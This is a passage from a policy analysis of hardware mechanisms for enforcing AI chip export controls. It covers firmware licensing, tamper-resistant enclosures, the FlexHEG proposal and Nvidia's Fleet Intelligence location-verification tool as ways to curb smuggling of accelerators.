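A chip with a remote kill switch runs until someone sends a command to stop it, so its owner may be able to defeat the switch by blocking the command. Under offline licensing, the chip stops when its licence expires unless a new one arrives. The issuer can still shut a customer down by withholding the next licence, but the chip keeps working until the current one expires. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) presents this predictability for the user as a feature of the design.

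An ordinary software licence locks one program, but the owner still controls the computer and can run a different program or perhaps alter the locked one. Licensing firmware runs beneath all the programs, and the chip won't start if its designer hasn't signed the firmware.

A fixed performance cap, like the one built into Nvidia's H20, is the same for every owner and never changes. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) points out that such caps don't help a government that wants approved users to run the most advanced models. With licensing, an approved buyer gets the chip's full speed, and the issuer can later withdraw that access.

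### How the chip checks a licence

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a minimal version that a designer could deliver as a firmware update.

1. When the chip starts, it checks the designer's signature on the firmware and rejects any altered version.
2. The firmware looks for a stored licence. The file contains the identity number of one chip, a serial number for the licence, and an allowance of clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work.
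3. The firmware checks the issuer's signature, confirms that the identity number is its own, and confirms that the serial number is higher than that of any licence it has used before.
4. It permanently records the serial number, adds the allowance to a meter and lets the chip compute.
5. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero the chip halts and looks for another licence.

The licence's signature prevents forgery, its identity number prevents use on more than one chip, and its serial number prevents reuse. Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 cycles. At 1.7 billion cycles a second, roughly the speed of an H100, the licence would last just under seven days.

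The permanent record limits how often licences can be renewed. Petrie suggests keeping it in the chip's one-time fuses, which cannot be restored once blown, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If a chip has 100 spare fuses and blows one per licence, weekly licences would use them up in less than two years. To last five years, each licence would have to run for about 18 days. In this design, switching the chip off also forfeits the rest of the current licence, so restarts use up fuses faster. Longer licences would use fewer fuses, but a regulator would then take longer to cut off stolen chips.

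In Petrie's alternative, the chip creates a new request containing random data each time it starts, and accepts only a signed reply to that request. The chip doesn't need a record of old licences, but staff at a data centre without an internet connection would have to carry messages back and forth at every restart.

Counting cycles also means that a chip in storage uses none of its allowance, so an owner could save up licences for later. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest a protected real-time clock, which would let a licence expire on a set date. Petrie proposes that the issuer ask for proof that a chip has used its earlier licences before sending more.

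### Who supplies the parts

| Part | What it does | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Signed firmware and start-up check | Stops altered or outdated firmware from running | Designer, sometimes with a component on the board |
| Identity number and secret key | Tie a licence to one chip and let the chip prove what firmware it runs | Designer specifies them; the packaging house or a later tier installs them |
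| Protected meter and memory | Count use and record spent licences | Designer, in circuits the foundry makes |
| Issuer | Decides who may compute, and signs licences | A regulator or group of regulators |
| Delivery | Carries requests and licences | Data-centre operator, perhaps through the designer's servers |

The chip designer supplies most of the technology for firmware licensing, and Nvidia already has much of it. Petrie concluded from Nvidia's product documents that the H100 can verify its firmware and block reverting to older versions. On one H100 card, a device called the CEC checks the firmware before it lets the GPU start. The documents don't show how much protected memory is free to record licences.

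To check a licence, a chip needs only its identity number and the issuer's public key. The chip uses its own secret key for attestation, which lets the issuer confirm that the chip runs the licensing firmware and can't be rolled back to firmware without licensing. The chip's tamper resistance determines how well that key is protected from an owner with laboratory tools.

Two more keys are held outside the chip. The designer signs firmware with one, and the issuer signs licences with the other. A thief could use the issuer's key to forge licences, or the designer's key to sign firmware that doesn't require one. Petrie would keep designers out of licensing decisions because refusing customers is bad for their business, but would let them distribute the licences. This separation has limits in a firmware-only scheme, since the designer could always sign a new version without the licence check.

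Server integrators and resellers supply no essential part, but they would have to help, because the issuer may refuse a new owner's request if it doesn't know about a lawful resale.

### The 2024 proposals and their later ratings

In October 2023, BIS asked for ideas for hardware that could limit the training of large AI models and said it might exempt chips with such hardware from export controls. Two studies examined the idea in January 2024.

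CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposed putting a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would block the chip unless its firmware was current and it had an operating licence, if the rules required one. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to build adequate security. In the meantime, it suggested an early firmware version for chips going to places with a high risk of diversion, followed by chips that would show an inspector signs of tampering.

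The other study, by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, divided licensing into a licence, a meter and a "throttling action", which takes effect when the allowance runs out. The meter could count arithmetic operations, memory traffic or energy as well as time. In RAND's version of offline licensing, an expired licence would cut a GPU to 1 percent of its performance. The chip would then be too slow for serious AI work but could presumably still report its state and accept a new licence.

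In April 2024, Petrie gave the most optimistic timetable, estimating three months for a proof of concept, six for a sturdier version, and perhaps a year to reach existing chips. Later assessments were more cautious. O'Gara and colleagues, drawing on an August 2024 workshop that included hardware-security researchers, called research on AI licensing "nascent". They asked whether the usual start-up checks would work when the chip's owner is the attacker, and how an issuer could manage licences for hundreds of thousands of chips.

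*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 governance mechanisms on a four-point scale. It gave hardware-enforced licensing the second-lowest rating, "requires R&D", which means the mechanism is technically plausible but has no working prototype. It rated software location checks one step higher. Ansari took the more conservative view wherever sources disagreed, but in July 2026 Ma and Forzani also described enforcement features as largely policy proposals.

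Petrie and Ansari could both be right, because Petrie estimated the time needed for firmware that a well-equipped attacker might defeat, whereas Ansari rated hardware that should withstand one. But the year Petrie estimated has long since passed. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) attributes the slow progress of hardware governance to problems with adoption rather than technical feasibility. That seems a fair explanation for the firmware version, because no designer has had much reason to ship it. Petrie and CNAS both hoped that companies would build licensing in return for access to markets the controls had closed, but that reward shrinks each time Washington loosens the controls without asking for licensing. The hardware version also still has an engineering problem.

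### Mining limits and paid activation

Nvidia has already tried to restrict what buyers do with its chips. In February 2021 it announced that its GeForce RTX 3060 gaming card would mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum at about half speed, because miners were buying up cards that gamers wanted. The limit relied on the driver software, the firmware and the chip checking one another. Within weeks, Nvidia mistakenly released a developer driver that lifted the limit in some setups. By 2022, outside programmers had restored full mining speed.

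Hobbyists and mining companies seeking a modest profit beat Nvidia's mining limit with software. A state buyer would have more money, more time and physical possession of thousands of chips, so it could do at least as well against a lock of the same kind. But the mining limit was harder to build than a licence check. Nvidia had to recognise mining and slow it down without slowing games, which let miners look for forms of the work that the limiter missed. Petrie notes that a licence check doesn't need to distinguish one kind of work from another, because it stops everything.

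The driver mistake is more relevant to licensing. Petrie warns that if a designer signs a faulty firmware release, owners can use the flaw indefinitely on chips that have not yet moved to a later version. A state buyer that wanted to unlock thousands of chips would probably look for such a release before trying to alter chips one by one.

Intel's On Demand scheme was closer to offline licensing. Intel sold Xeon server processors with some specialised circuits switched off, and customers could pay once to activate them or pay according to use. RAND pointed to it as a similar commercial product. It shows that a chip maker can build cryptographic activation and metering into server processors and sell them. But Intel locked extra features that customers could do without, so few people had much reason to attack the lock, and a lack of known breaches would be very weak evidence that it could withstand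 a state.

Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* reports that Intel archived the supporting code in November 2025 and has apparently abandoned the programme. Critics had complained about paying again for circuits already inside a processor they owned. A lawful buyer who can choose between suppliers may feel the same about an accelerator that needs permission to keep running.

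Export law also has a precedent. BIS does not apply one of its encryption controls to products whose encryption is unusable until someone activates it with a licence key. The agency therefore already accepts, for encryption, that a digital lock can change a product's legal status. Accelerators would be a harder case because buyers would have much more to gain by breaking the lock.

### What licensing adds to a location check

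The main argument for licensing is that it works without a network and acts on the chip itself. Pings can't reach an offline data centre, but under Petrie's design the operator could email the chips' identity numbers and load the licences that came back. Licensing also narrows the gap between detection and enforcement, because an unlicensed chip stops working even if nobody knows where it is. Grey-market buyers would have little reason to pay a markup for a chip that might stop working in a few weeks.

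But an offline licence can be delivered to a chip anywhere, so a front company in Malaysia could apply for licences as the lawful owner and pass them on to chips in China. Petrie acknowledges that smugglers could keep their chips running with false applications. Licensing would still make smuggling harder, because the smuggler would have to lie to the regulator every few weeks, and the regulator could ask for more evidence each time. If an inspector found chips missing, the issuer could stop renewing their licences.

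The issuer therefore needs some independent check on where the chips are. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that new chips should have to prove their location to function. This would stop a front company from forwarding licences, but it would also give up the advantage of working offline. As a compromise, a regulator could give long licences to offline sites that inspectors visit, and give everyone else short licences that depend on a recent ping.

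How much this would hinder a state buyer depends on whether one successful attack works on every chip. Petrie considers cheap attacks that scale to thousands of chips the most important to prevent. Ansari argues that even a state could not economically alter thousands of chips individually, and worries more about a back door inserted during design or manufacture. A scheme that forced a state to attack its chips one at a time would be valuable even if every attack succeeded.

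### The cost of a wrong refusal

Licensing can stop honest customers' chips by mistake. O'Gara and colleagues note that even a low rate of false alarms matters in a cluster of thousands of chips. If each chip had a one-in-a-million chance per day of wrongly rejecting its licence, this would happen about once every ten days in a cluster of 100,000 chips. A training run using all the chips may have to pause each time. A fault at the issuer would be much worse, since it could leave every customer's chips without new licences at once.

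The simplest remedy is to let chips store several licences in advance, as Petrie suggests, with the issuer choosing how many to hand out. But a month of spare licences would also let a thief use a stolen chip for a month.

Another remedy is a gentler fallback that slows the chip. Ma and Forzani simulated an Nvidia A100, an older data-centre GPU, and tested ways to slow it by restricting its memory system. Their aim was to restrain a misbehaving AI model, but a licence could trigger the same controls. The strongest controls cut performance by up to 80 percent when they reduced a resource to an eighth of its normal level. Shrinking one shared memory store badly slowed the stage in which a language model reads its prompt, but barely affected the stage in which it writes its answer. A licensing scheme would need to combine several controls to slow both.

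Cutting a chip's speed by 80 percent would harm an honest customer much less than stopping the chip entirely. But a smuggler would keep a fifth of the speed, so five unlicensed chips could do roughly the work of one licensed chip. At RAND's figure of 1 percent of full speed, it would take a hundred.

### Who may refuse a licence

An issuer that can refuse a licence has power over every business that depends on the chips. Ansari thinks the main objection to disabling chips remotely is political, because it would give a few chip-producing countries, chiefly the United States, leverage that importing countries won't accept. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, NVIDIA argues against designs in which a single vulnerability can shut down a system.

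The usual reply is to divide the power. Petrie suggests that a licence could require signatures from several regulators, perhaps two-thirds of an approved group. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) likewise suggests requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

Under licensing, regulators enforce the rules by refusing to sign, so the number of signatures required matters. If *n* regulators hold keys and a licence needs *k* signatures, a forger must obtain *k* keys, while *n* − *k* + 1 regulators can block a licence by refusing to sign. With nine regulators and a two-thirds rule, a forger needs six keys and four regulators can block a licence. Requiring all nine signatures makes forgery hardest but lets any one government shut down every chip. If one signature is enough, no government can cut off a customer alone, but a single stolen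 key defeats the scheme. A majority rule is a reasonable compromise, though Ansari notes that nobody has worked out such an arrangement in detail.

### Chips already sold

Petrie's design could in principle reach chips already in data centres, because it needs only new firmware. But the owner has to install that firmware, and a smuggler has good reason not to. The design's protection against old firmware works only after the owner has updated the chip once. Petrie suggests that governments could require the update by law where they have the power, or make it a condition of favourable treatment for future purchases. Designers could also make it a condition of the warranty. These measures would work on companies that want more chips and support through lawful channels, but would not reach the smuggled chips already in China.

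Every month of delay adds to the stock of chips without licensing. Ansari reports CNAS's estimates that secure hardware would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread, or five and a half to eight years in all. Older chips lose value in the meantime. O'Gara and colleagues assume that an accelerator lasts about three years, after which a smuggler would need to replace it, possibly with a model that has the lock built in. But the owner of an H100 that still runs after three years could keep using it without a licence for as long as it was worth the cost of the electricity.

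## Tamper evidence and tamper resistance

Location pings and licensing firmware depend on something inside the chip that the owner must not be able to copy or change, such as a secret key or a usage meter. Ordinary hardware security protects the owner's data from other people, but O'Gara and colleagues point out that with governance features the attacker may be the owner, who can keep the chip for years in a building that outsiders can't enter.

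### Three kinds of protection

Tamper evidence leaves a trace when someone opens or alters the hardware. The foil seal under the cap of a medicine bottle does this. It is easy to tear but hard to put back, so the next person can tell that someone has opened the bottle.

Tamper resistance makes hardware difficult to open, as the steel casing of a cash machine does. O'Gara and colleagues call hardware tamper-resistant if attacking it costs more than some attackers can spend, and tamper-proof only if no relevant attacker could afford the attack. The same casing could therefore count as tamper-proof when the only relevant attacker is a small reseller, but not when a government might attack it.

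Hardware with tamper response reacts when someone tampers with it. For example, a shop's card terminal holds secret keys that protect customers' payments, and sensors inside it erase those keys if someone opens the case. The terminal then can't take payments. IBM sells security modules for servers that work the same way.

A device can have any of these properties without the others. For example, a good lock is hard to open but may show no sign of having been picked, and a paper seal makes tampering obvious but doesn't prevent it.

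The right tamper response depends on what the hardware is protecting. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, distinguish between proving what a chip has done and preventing what it might do. For location pings, erasing the chip's signing key is enough, because the chip can then no longer sign a reply. The chip can still compute, however, so a licensing scheme would need a response that permanently disables it, for example by changing its internal fuses or damaging its circuits with a voltage surge. A false alarm would then destroy an expensive accelerator.

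Sensors also need power, so a battery would have to keep them running during shipping and storage, which O'Gara and colleagues compare to keeping frozen goods cold in transit. An alternative is to derive the chip's key from physical measurements of its enclosure. If someone cuts into the enclosure, the measurements change and the key can't be recreated, even if the power was off at the time. Petrie and Aarne warn that recreating the key may take seconds, too slow to stop some attacks, so this design would still need active sensors while the chip runs.

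### Where the protection can sit

Tamper protection can be applied at any level from the silicon to the shipping crate. The further it is from the silicon, the less of it remains after someone takes the server apart.

| Layer | Possible feature | What it protects | If someone takes the server apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon | Self-erasing memory, fuses, sensors | Keys, meters and firmware checks | Stays with the chip |
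| Package | Tough or tamper-evident material around the chip and its memory | Connections between the chip and its memory | Stays with the packaged chip |
| Board | Sealed enclosure around the module | The accelerator and any security processor beside it | Survives if the module stays whole |
| Server chassis | Seal or switch on the lid | The set of modules inside | A broken seal stays with the empty case |
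| Rack | Locks, seals, cameras | The set of servers and their cables | Ends when a server leaves the rack |
| Shipping crate | Numbered seal, powered sensor | The contents in transit | Ends when someone unpacks the crate |

A crate seal can show that a distributor never opened the crate while holding it. It can't show where the crate went or what happened to the server after it was unpacked. A chassis seal lasts longer, but an inspector would also have to match the case to the chips inside, since a smuggler could present a relabelled or dummy server.

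O'Gara and colleagues suggest pairing components to address the removal of parts from a server. Each part would check the identities of its neighbours and would not work in a new combination. They cite reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that rebuilt consumer graphics cards for use in data centres. Pairing would make such rebuilding harder, but it would also hinder legitimate repairs unless someone could authorise replacement parts.

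Repairs are the main argument against large enclosures. Petrie and Aarne think that an enclosure around a server tray or a whole rack would be quicker to design than one fitted closely to each chip. But an attacker who breaches it reaches every accelerator inside, and technicians have to open it whenever something fails. If 5 percent of accelerators need repair in a given year, an enclosure holding eight has a 66 percent chance of staying closed all year (0.95^8), while one holding a rack of 72, such as Nvidia's NVL72, has about a 2.5 percent chance. Designers could include spare accelerators so that the rack keeps working after a few failures, though this is harder in networks where a failed chip blocks traffic between the others.

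Small enclosures are hard to cool. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, while much of the research on tamper protection concerns low-power devices such as smart cards. A barrier between the chip and its cooler must be very thin and conduct heat well. If the cooler goes inside the enclosure instead, air or liquid has to pass through the wall. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling the openings with metal foam that blocks any straight path inside, and using radio signals to detect changes in its shape.

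### The FlexHEG proposal

FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, is the best-developed proposal for combining these protections. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), on Yoshua Bengio's website, describes an early version. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) sets out the fuller design, which ARIA, a British research funding agency, commissioned. The design is intended for agreements between rival states as well as export controls.

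The design puts a second, smaller processor in the same enclosure as the accelerator. This guarantee processor sits between the accelerator and everything else, so it can read the data and instructions that go in and out. It encrypts what leaves the enclosure and signs statements about what the accelerator has done. A developer could use it to prove, for example, that a model's training stayed below an agreed amount of computing, without revealing the model. The owner, a regulator or a group of states could also set rules that the processor enforces. If someone breaches the enclosure, a detection system wipes the secrets on both chips and can optionally disable the accelerator permanently. This system is separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

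Using a second processor removes the need to trust the accelerator. A small processor with a published design is easier for outsiders to check than an accelerator, which is huge, has a secret design and is built for speed. The small processor could also work beside accelerators from several designers.

Other tiers may also have a role. Building the guarantee processor into the accelerator or its board would give the best security, but Petrie and Aarne estimate that such chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI work. Modifying the network card that connects an accelerator to the rest of a data centre would be quicker, and a company other than the accelerator's designer might be able to do it. Petrie and Aarne add that large-scale use would still need the cooperation of designers or data-centre operators. Fitting the protective enclosure late would also let someone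 divert accelerators before it goes on, so someone would have to monitor every firm that handles the bare chip until then.

Petrie and Aarne set a goal of large-scale deployment by 2027 and divided the remaining work into four projects, with a total budget of $10 million to $100 million:

- a tamper-evident enclosure for existing accelerators, at 2 to 10 person-years
- a trustworthy guarantee processor, at 10 to 40 person-years for a new design
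- a reliable record of the calculations that a group of accelerators performs, at about 24 person-years
- software that checks those records against the rules automatically

The prototype they mention only measures an accelerator's power use. Scher and Thiergart (2024) thought in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that one version could probably be designed, tested and ready to fit to existing chips in less than two years. In April 2026 Ansari still classed this kind of metering as "requires R&D". He also described the single guarantee processor as a single point of failure, and noted that nobody had published how much passing all of an accelerator's traffic through it would reduce performance.

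Export enforcement needs much less than the full design. Petrie and colleagues note that location pings could work without most of it, including the detailed records of AI training, so the enclosure and the key inside it matter most. Among the projects with published estimates, the enclosure is also the smallest, at 2 to 10 person-years. But that estimate covers adapting existing seals, locks and cameras, which would fall far short of an enclosure that could resist a state.

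### Untrusted suppliers and years of possession

Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, list six reasons to doubt the security features in AI chips. These features have a mixed record, and chip companies rarely invite leading outside laboratories to attack their products before release. Security can also slow a chip or delay its launch, and customers pay for speed. Hardware flaws usually can't be fixed after manufacture. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, so chips with a serious flaw would probably stay in use until they wore out.

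The other two difficulties matter most for deciding which tier should carry a feature. A verifier may not trust the firms that designed and made the chip, since any of them could have left a hidden weakness. Baker and colleagues suggest that designers disclose the relevant parts of their designs and that inspectors take apart a random sample of finished chips, layer by layer, and compare them with the disclosed designs. This would be slow and expensive, and would require companies to reveal trade secrets.

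The seriousness of that problem depends on who is checking. Baker and colleagues focus especially on verification between the United States and China, where each side would doubt the other's suppliers. An American regulator enforcing export rules has less reason to doubt Nvidia or TSMC, and more reason to worry about smaller firms downstream that might fit an enclosure badly or leave it off. A foreign buyer might instead worry that an American designer had added a secret means of control. The 2024 FlexHEG memo left the security of the assembly chain out of its scope.

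The owner's long possession of the hardware is a harder problem. A talk listed at the security conference BSides Las Vegas (2025) argued that the usual protections are limited when an adversary has unlimited time with the hardware. Researchers with physical access have broken the protections of existing secure processors, though *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that machines in tightly guarded data centres are better protected because attackers can't reach them. That may reassure a cloud customer who trusts the provider, but it doesn't help a regulator who suspects the provider, since the provider employs the guards.

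O'Gara and colleagues argue that if designers fix known weaknesses in each new generation of chips, every two years or so, attackers have to start again each time. This limits the harm on new chips but does not protect older ones, which their owners can keep studying.

Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably defeat the best enclosures available now, but find it difficult to estimate the cost per device. For smuggling, that cost matters more than whether an attack is possible. At $30,000 for an H100, the grey-market markup that Epoch AI reports would leave a smuggler $15,000 to $30,000 per chip before expenses. If chips wouldn't run without a licence check, and defeating the enclosure around that check cost more than the markup for each chip, commercial smuggling would be unprofitable unless buyers accepted higher prices. A government that badly wanted the chips might pay those prices.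 *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that existing protections may well be insufficient for high-stakes agreements between states, and that new ones may need a joint design effort.

### Who looks at the seals

A broken seal on a server reveals tampering only when an inspector sees it. Baker and colleagues conclude that tamper-evident features need random inspections unless the hardware is also tamper-proof. The researcher David Dalrymple originally conceived FlexHEG as a device so secure that no authority would need to know who owned it or where it was. Petrie and colleagues gave up this goal for early versions. They expect these to need occasional inspections, which require a registry of owners and locations.

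Inspectors can find missing chips more easily than altered ones. If an owner has tampered with 1 percent of the chips at a large site, a random sample of 50 has a 39 percent chance of including one of them (1 − 0.99^50). Inspectors would need to check about 300 chips for a 95 percent chance, and examining a seal takes longer than reading a serial number. O'Gara and colleagues also see a clear limit to how thorough on-site inspections can be.

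Cameras can record activity between visits, and many data centres already have them, but the operator usually controls the recordings. Avellar would ideally use the tamper-proof cameras that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to monitor nuclear sites, but these are not sold commercially. She identifies an ordinary model that appears suitable, although she couldn't confirm that it records its location and the time in the footage.

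Hardware that responds to tampering can send some of the evidence to the regulator. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator regularly send a signal that all is well, so that investigators can look into any that stops sending it. As with a missed ping, the regulator would still have to find out why the signal stopped.

Ansari argues that the right standard is the one the IAEA applies, which is a good chance of detecting tampering rather than hardware that nobody can open. That standard suits a treaty between states, because a government that turns inspectors away raises suspicion and can't disappear. It suits shell companies less well, because they can dissolve within months of an inspection, and a company set up to make one purchase has little reason to fear losing future supplies.

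Scher and Thiergart note that physical inspections could begin immediately if governments could get inspectors into the data centres. After a server is sold, its operator and the technicians who repair it have routine access to it, but BIS and outside auditors do not. An operator under suspicion can't be the only one checking its own seals. Technicians have to break seals to do their work, so a scheme would need rules on who may reseal a server and who records the resealing. A designer may see a module again if the customer returns it under warranty, but a smuggler has good reason not to return one.

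## The chip designer

Every feature described so far depends on the chip designer at some point, because the designer decides what goes into the chip and signs the firmware that runs on it. People who want designers to carry most of the job rely on four premises:

1. Few companies design advanced accelerators, so a government has few to deal with.
2. The designer controls the architecture and the firmware keys, so it can add a feature that others can't easily alter.
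3. A feature inside the chip goes wherever the chip goes.
4. The designer keeps in touch with its chips after the sale, through drivers, repairs and updates.

Nvidia is the obvious company to test them on, because it sells the most accelerators and already has a tracking tool in service.

### One dominant firm

Windows Central's *We don't install secret tracking devices in our products* put Nvidia's share of the accelerator market at an estimated 90 percent in 2025. Estimates like this usually count chips that are sold and leave out those that cloud companies build for themselves, so they are a poor measure of who holds the world's computing power. Sales matter more for smuggling, because a front company can only divert chips it can buy. A rule that bound only Nvidia would probably cover most of the chips smuggled today.

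But with so few firms, a government depends on what one company notices and chooses to report. According to the *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Senator Tim Scott, the committee's chair, opened the 3 December 2026 hearing by asking whether American companies could be trusted with such technology without permanent oversight.

### Control of the chip

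The premise about control has the strongest support. Representative Bill Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters in 2025 that Nvidia's products already contained much of the technology needed to track them, and independent experts agreed. Major changes to a chip's architecture typically take two to three years, but Transformer reports an IAPS estimate that a roll-out using existing chips could take as little as six months.

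The designer doesn't have to do everything itself, however. The H100 demonstration that Transformer described used landmark servers from Google's cloud service. A government could likewise have someone other than Nvidia run the servers and read the results, but it would still need Nvidia to certify which keys belong to genuine chips.

### After the sale

A key or firmware inside the chip survives resale, but the new owner can leave the feature unused and controls the server that would have to relay a ping.

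The designer's continuing contact with the chip has a similar weakness. An owner can get drivers without proving where the chip is, and can run old ones for years. According to Nvidia's *Usage*, the company's monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, accepts drivers as old as version 510, from early 2022. Nvidia could refuse to repair a suspect chip, but someone who bought it from a smuggler probably never expected a warranty.

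Nvidia has much more influence over companies that want its next generation of chips. The venture capitalist Tunguz (2026), in *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals*, notes that neoclouds also need Nvidia's balance sheet to finance their growth, and that Nvidia has been tightening the terms. Nvidia can demand things of these companies that it could never demand of an anonymous owner in Shenzhen. So the designer's influence after the sale is mostly over repeat customers, which excludes shell companies set up for a single purchase.

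### What Nvidia gains from not looking

Nvidia is paid for a chip whether or not someone later diverts it. At $30,000 each, Epoch AI's central estimate of 466,000 chips smuggled over two years comes to roughly $7 billion a year, or about 3 percent of Nvidia's fiscal 2026 revenue. A company might well tolerate questions about that share of its revenue, but it seems unlikely to risk its export licences to protect it.

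Nvidia has more to lose if lawful foreign customers stop trusting its products. Transformer reports that the company treats tracking and backdoors as the same problem because both could reduce trust overseas and, with it, Nvidia's market share. In a 2025 Bloomberg report, Droulers quotes Huang as saying that the United States "should be maximizing American technology around the world."

Events in China gave Nvidia some reason for the worry. Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025) reported that Beijing summoned Nvidia's representatives in July 2025 over location tracking and other alleged security risks in the H20. The Chinese side said that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could be located and shut down remotely. Commenters on Schneier on Security's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025) ridiculed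 this claim. Days after the summons, a senior US official said that Washington was discussing software or physical changes to help track chips. Nvidia therefore had a commercial reason to avoid discussing tracking in public, regardless of what its engineers could do.

Another limit is that the designer knows little about users. A feature in the chip can help show where the chip is, but Nvidia relies on its customers for information about who has it and what they use it for.

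### How Fleet Intelligence works

In December 2025, The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, a Reuters report, described an optional software update that Nvidia had already demonstrated in private and that could indicate which country a chip was in. In its own announcement, Nvidia described a tool for keeping a fleet of GPUs healthy. It stressed that customers would install the software themselves and could choose not to, and stated that its GPUs have no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. The software became generally available in 2026, free of charge.

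It works roughly as follows.

1. The data-centre operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent runs on the server's own operating system, and Nvidia publishes its source code.
2. The operator enrols the server with a code from its Nvidia account. The server appears on the operator's dashboard within about five minutes.
3. The agent reads the GPUs' power use, temperature, workload, memory traffic and errors, along with the versions of their software, and sends them to Nvidia's cloud service. It can't change any settings.
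4. Once a day, or on request, the agent collects measurements of the GPU's firmware, which the chip signs with a key of its own. A separate Nvidia service compares them with the values it expects and returns a pass or a fail.
5. Nvidia's service adds the server to an inventory that the operator can download.

According to Nvidia's *Get inventory report*, each server's inventory entry has fields for the GPUs' serial numbers, the server's public internet address, its location (city, country and coordinates), the result of the firmware check, and the date the server was first enrolled. An entry can also show the date the server was removed, which is useful for enforcement because an operator who withdraws a hundred servers in the week before an inspection leaves a dated record.

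The operator can also have Nvidia sign the inventory. According to Nvidia's *Reports*, anyone with the company's public key can then confirm that Fleet Intelligence produced the file and that nobody has altered it since. BIS could therefore accept the file from an operator without trusting the operator not to edit it. But the signature doesn't verify the information the agent sent, so Nvidia would still sign the file if that information were false.

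### How well it establishes identity and location

The evidence for a chip's identity is good on recent models. A Blackwell or Vera Rubin chip signs its own measurements, so an operator can't claim to have one just by typing in a serial number. Nvidia does not offer this check for the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. Fleet Intelligence can monitor Hopper chips, but it relies on what its agent reports from a machine the operator controls. This gap matters because many of the known smuggling cases involve Hopper chips. TechRepublic's *Nvidia Calls DeepSeek Smuggling Claims 'Far-Fetched'* mentions a single US case involving more than $160 million worth of H100s and H200s.

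The evidence for location is harder to judge. Reuters reported that the software would use time delay, which suggests a form of the pings described earlier. Tom's Hardware described the result as approximate. Nvidia's description of the inventory lists fields for city and coordinates but does not explain how they are calculated. The method matters because an operator can disguise a server's internet address much more easily than it can speed up a chip's signed reply.

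Operators can sort their servers into "compute zones", which Nvidia describes as groups in the same physical or cloud location. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* shows that new servers start out unassigned and that the operator puts them into zones. A zone named "Kuala Lumpur" therefore records only the operator's claim that the servers are there. Tom's Hardware misread the zones as a sign that the software can detect where the hardware is.

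### What changes when Nvidia requires it

Tom's Hardware pointed out in 2025 that an optional tool might do little against smugglers. The Heritage Foundation argued that Nvidia already had the service but that there was no standard requirement to use it. Nvidia moved some way towards this on 30 November 2026 by announcing that it would require Fleet Intelligence for neocloud providers outside the United States. The company described it as a tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits, and said that it already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs.

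That number is small compared with Nvidia's sales. At $30,000 each, 100,000 GPUs would cost $3 billion, while Tunguz puts Nvidia's data-centre revenue at $107.6 billion in a single quarter of 2026. And 100,000 GPUs is less than a quarter of the number of chips that Epoch AI thinks smugglers took to China in 2024 and 2025.

The requirement makes a server's failure to report more informative. While the tool was optional, Nvidia could learn nothing from a missing server, since most customers had never installed the tool. Once a neocloud has to report, it must explain any missing server. Resellers also have a reason to cooperate. In Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026), Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with a hub in Malaysia, says his firm will adopt the tool if it helps its customers get approved for GPUs. He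 also worries that honest customers who have already passed background checks now face another layer of compliance.

Most of the process still depends on the customer, who installs the agent, enrols the servers, keeps them connected and can withdraw them, as any operator needs to do when it retires a machine. The customer also chooses how long the service keeps its data, which is 365 days by default. At sites without a network, the agent can write its readings to a file, but a file carried out of the building can't show how quickly a chip replied, so it is poor evidence of location.

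Suppose a Malaysian neocloud buys 2,000 accelerators and enrols 1,500 of them. Every report it sends could be accurate without the other 500 ever appearing. If Nvidia sold the chips directly to the neocloud, it could find the shortfall by comparing the reports with the serial numbers in its sales records. If the chips went through a server integrator and then a distributor, Nvidia would know which integrator bought them but might not know they went to this neocloud. It would then need the other firms' records to tell that 500 chips were missing.

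The requirement also leaves out many buyers, including neoclouds based in the United States and companies and universities that run their own servers. C4ADS (2026), a research group in Washington that studies illicit networks, describes purchases by universities and transshipment through South-East Asia as active routes for restricted Nvidia chips into China. The requirement doesn't cover either route, because universities aren't neoclouds and firms that only ship servers onward never switch them on.

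On the same day, Nvidia also said it would keep visiting customers' sites to check that products are where they should be, and would apply the new BIS remote-access rule worldwide. It created the posts of chief compliance officer, who will report to both the chief executive and the board, and vice president for global intelligence, whose team will deal with the intelligence agencies. The board had already set up a committee to oversee national security and export controls. The reporting line to the board may matter more than the new titles, because a compliance officer who answered only to the chief executive would struggle to stop a sale the chief executive wanted.

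### What Nvidia has said about diversion

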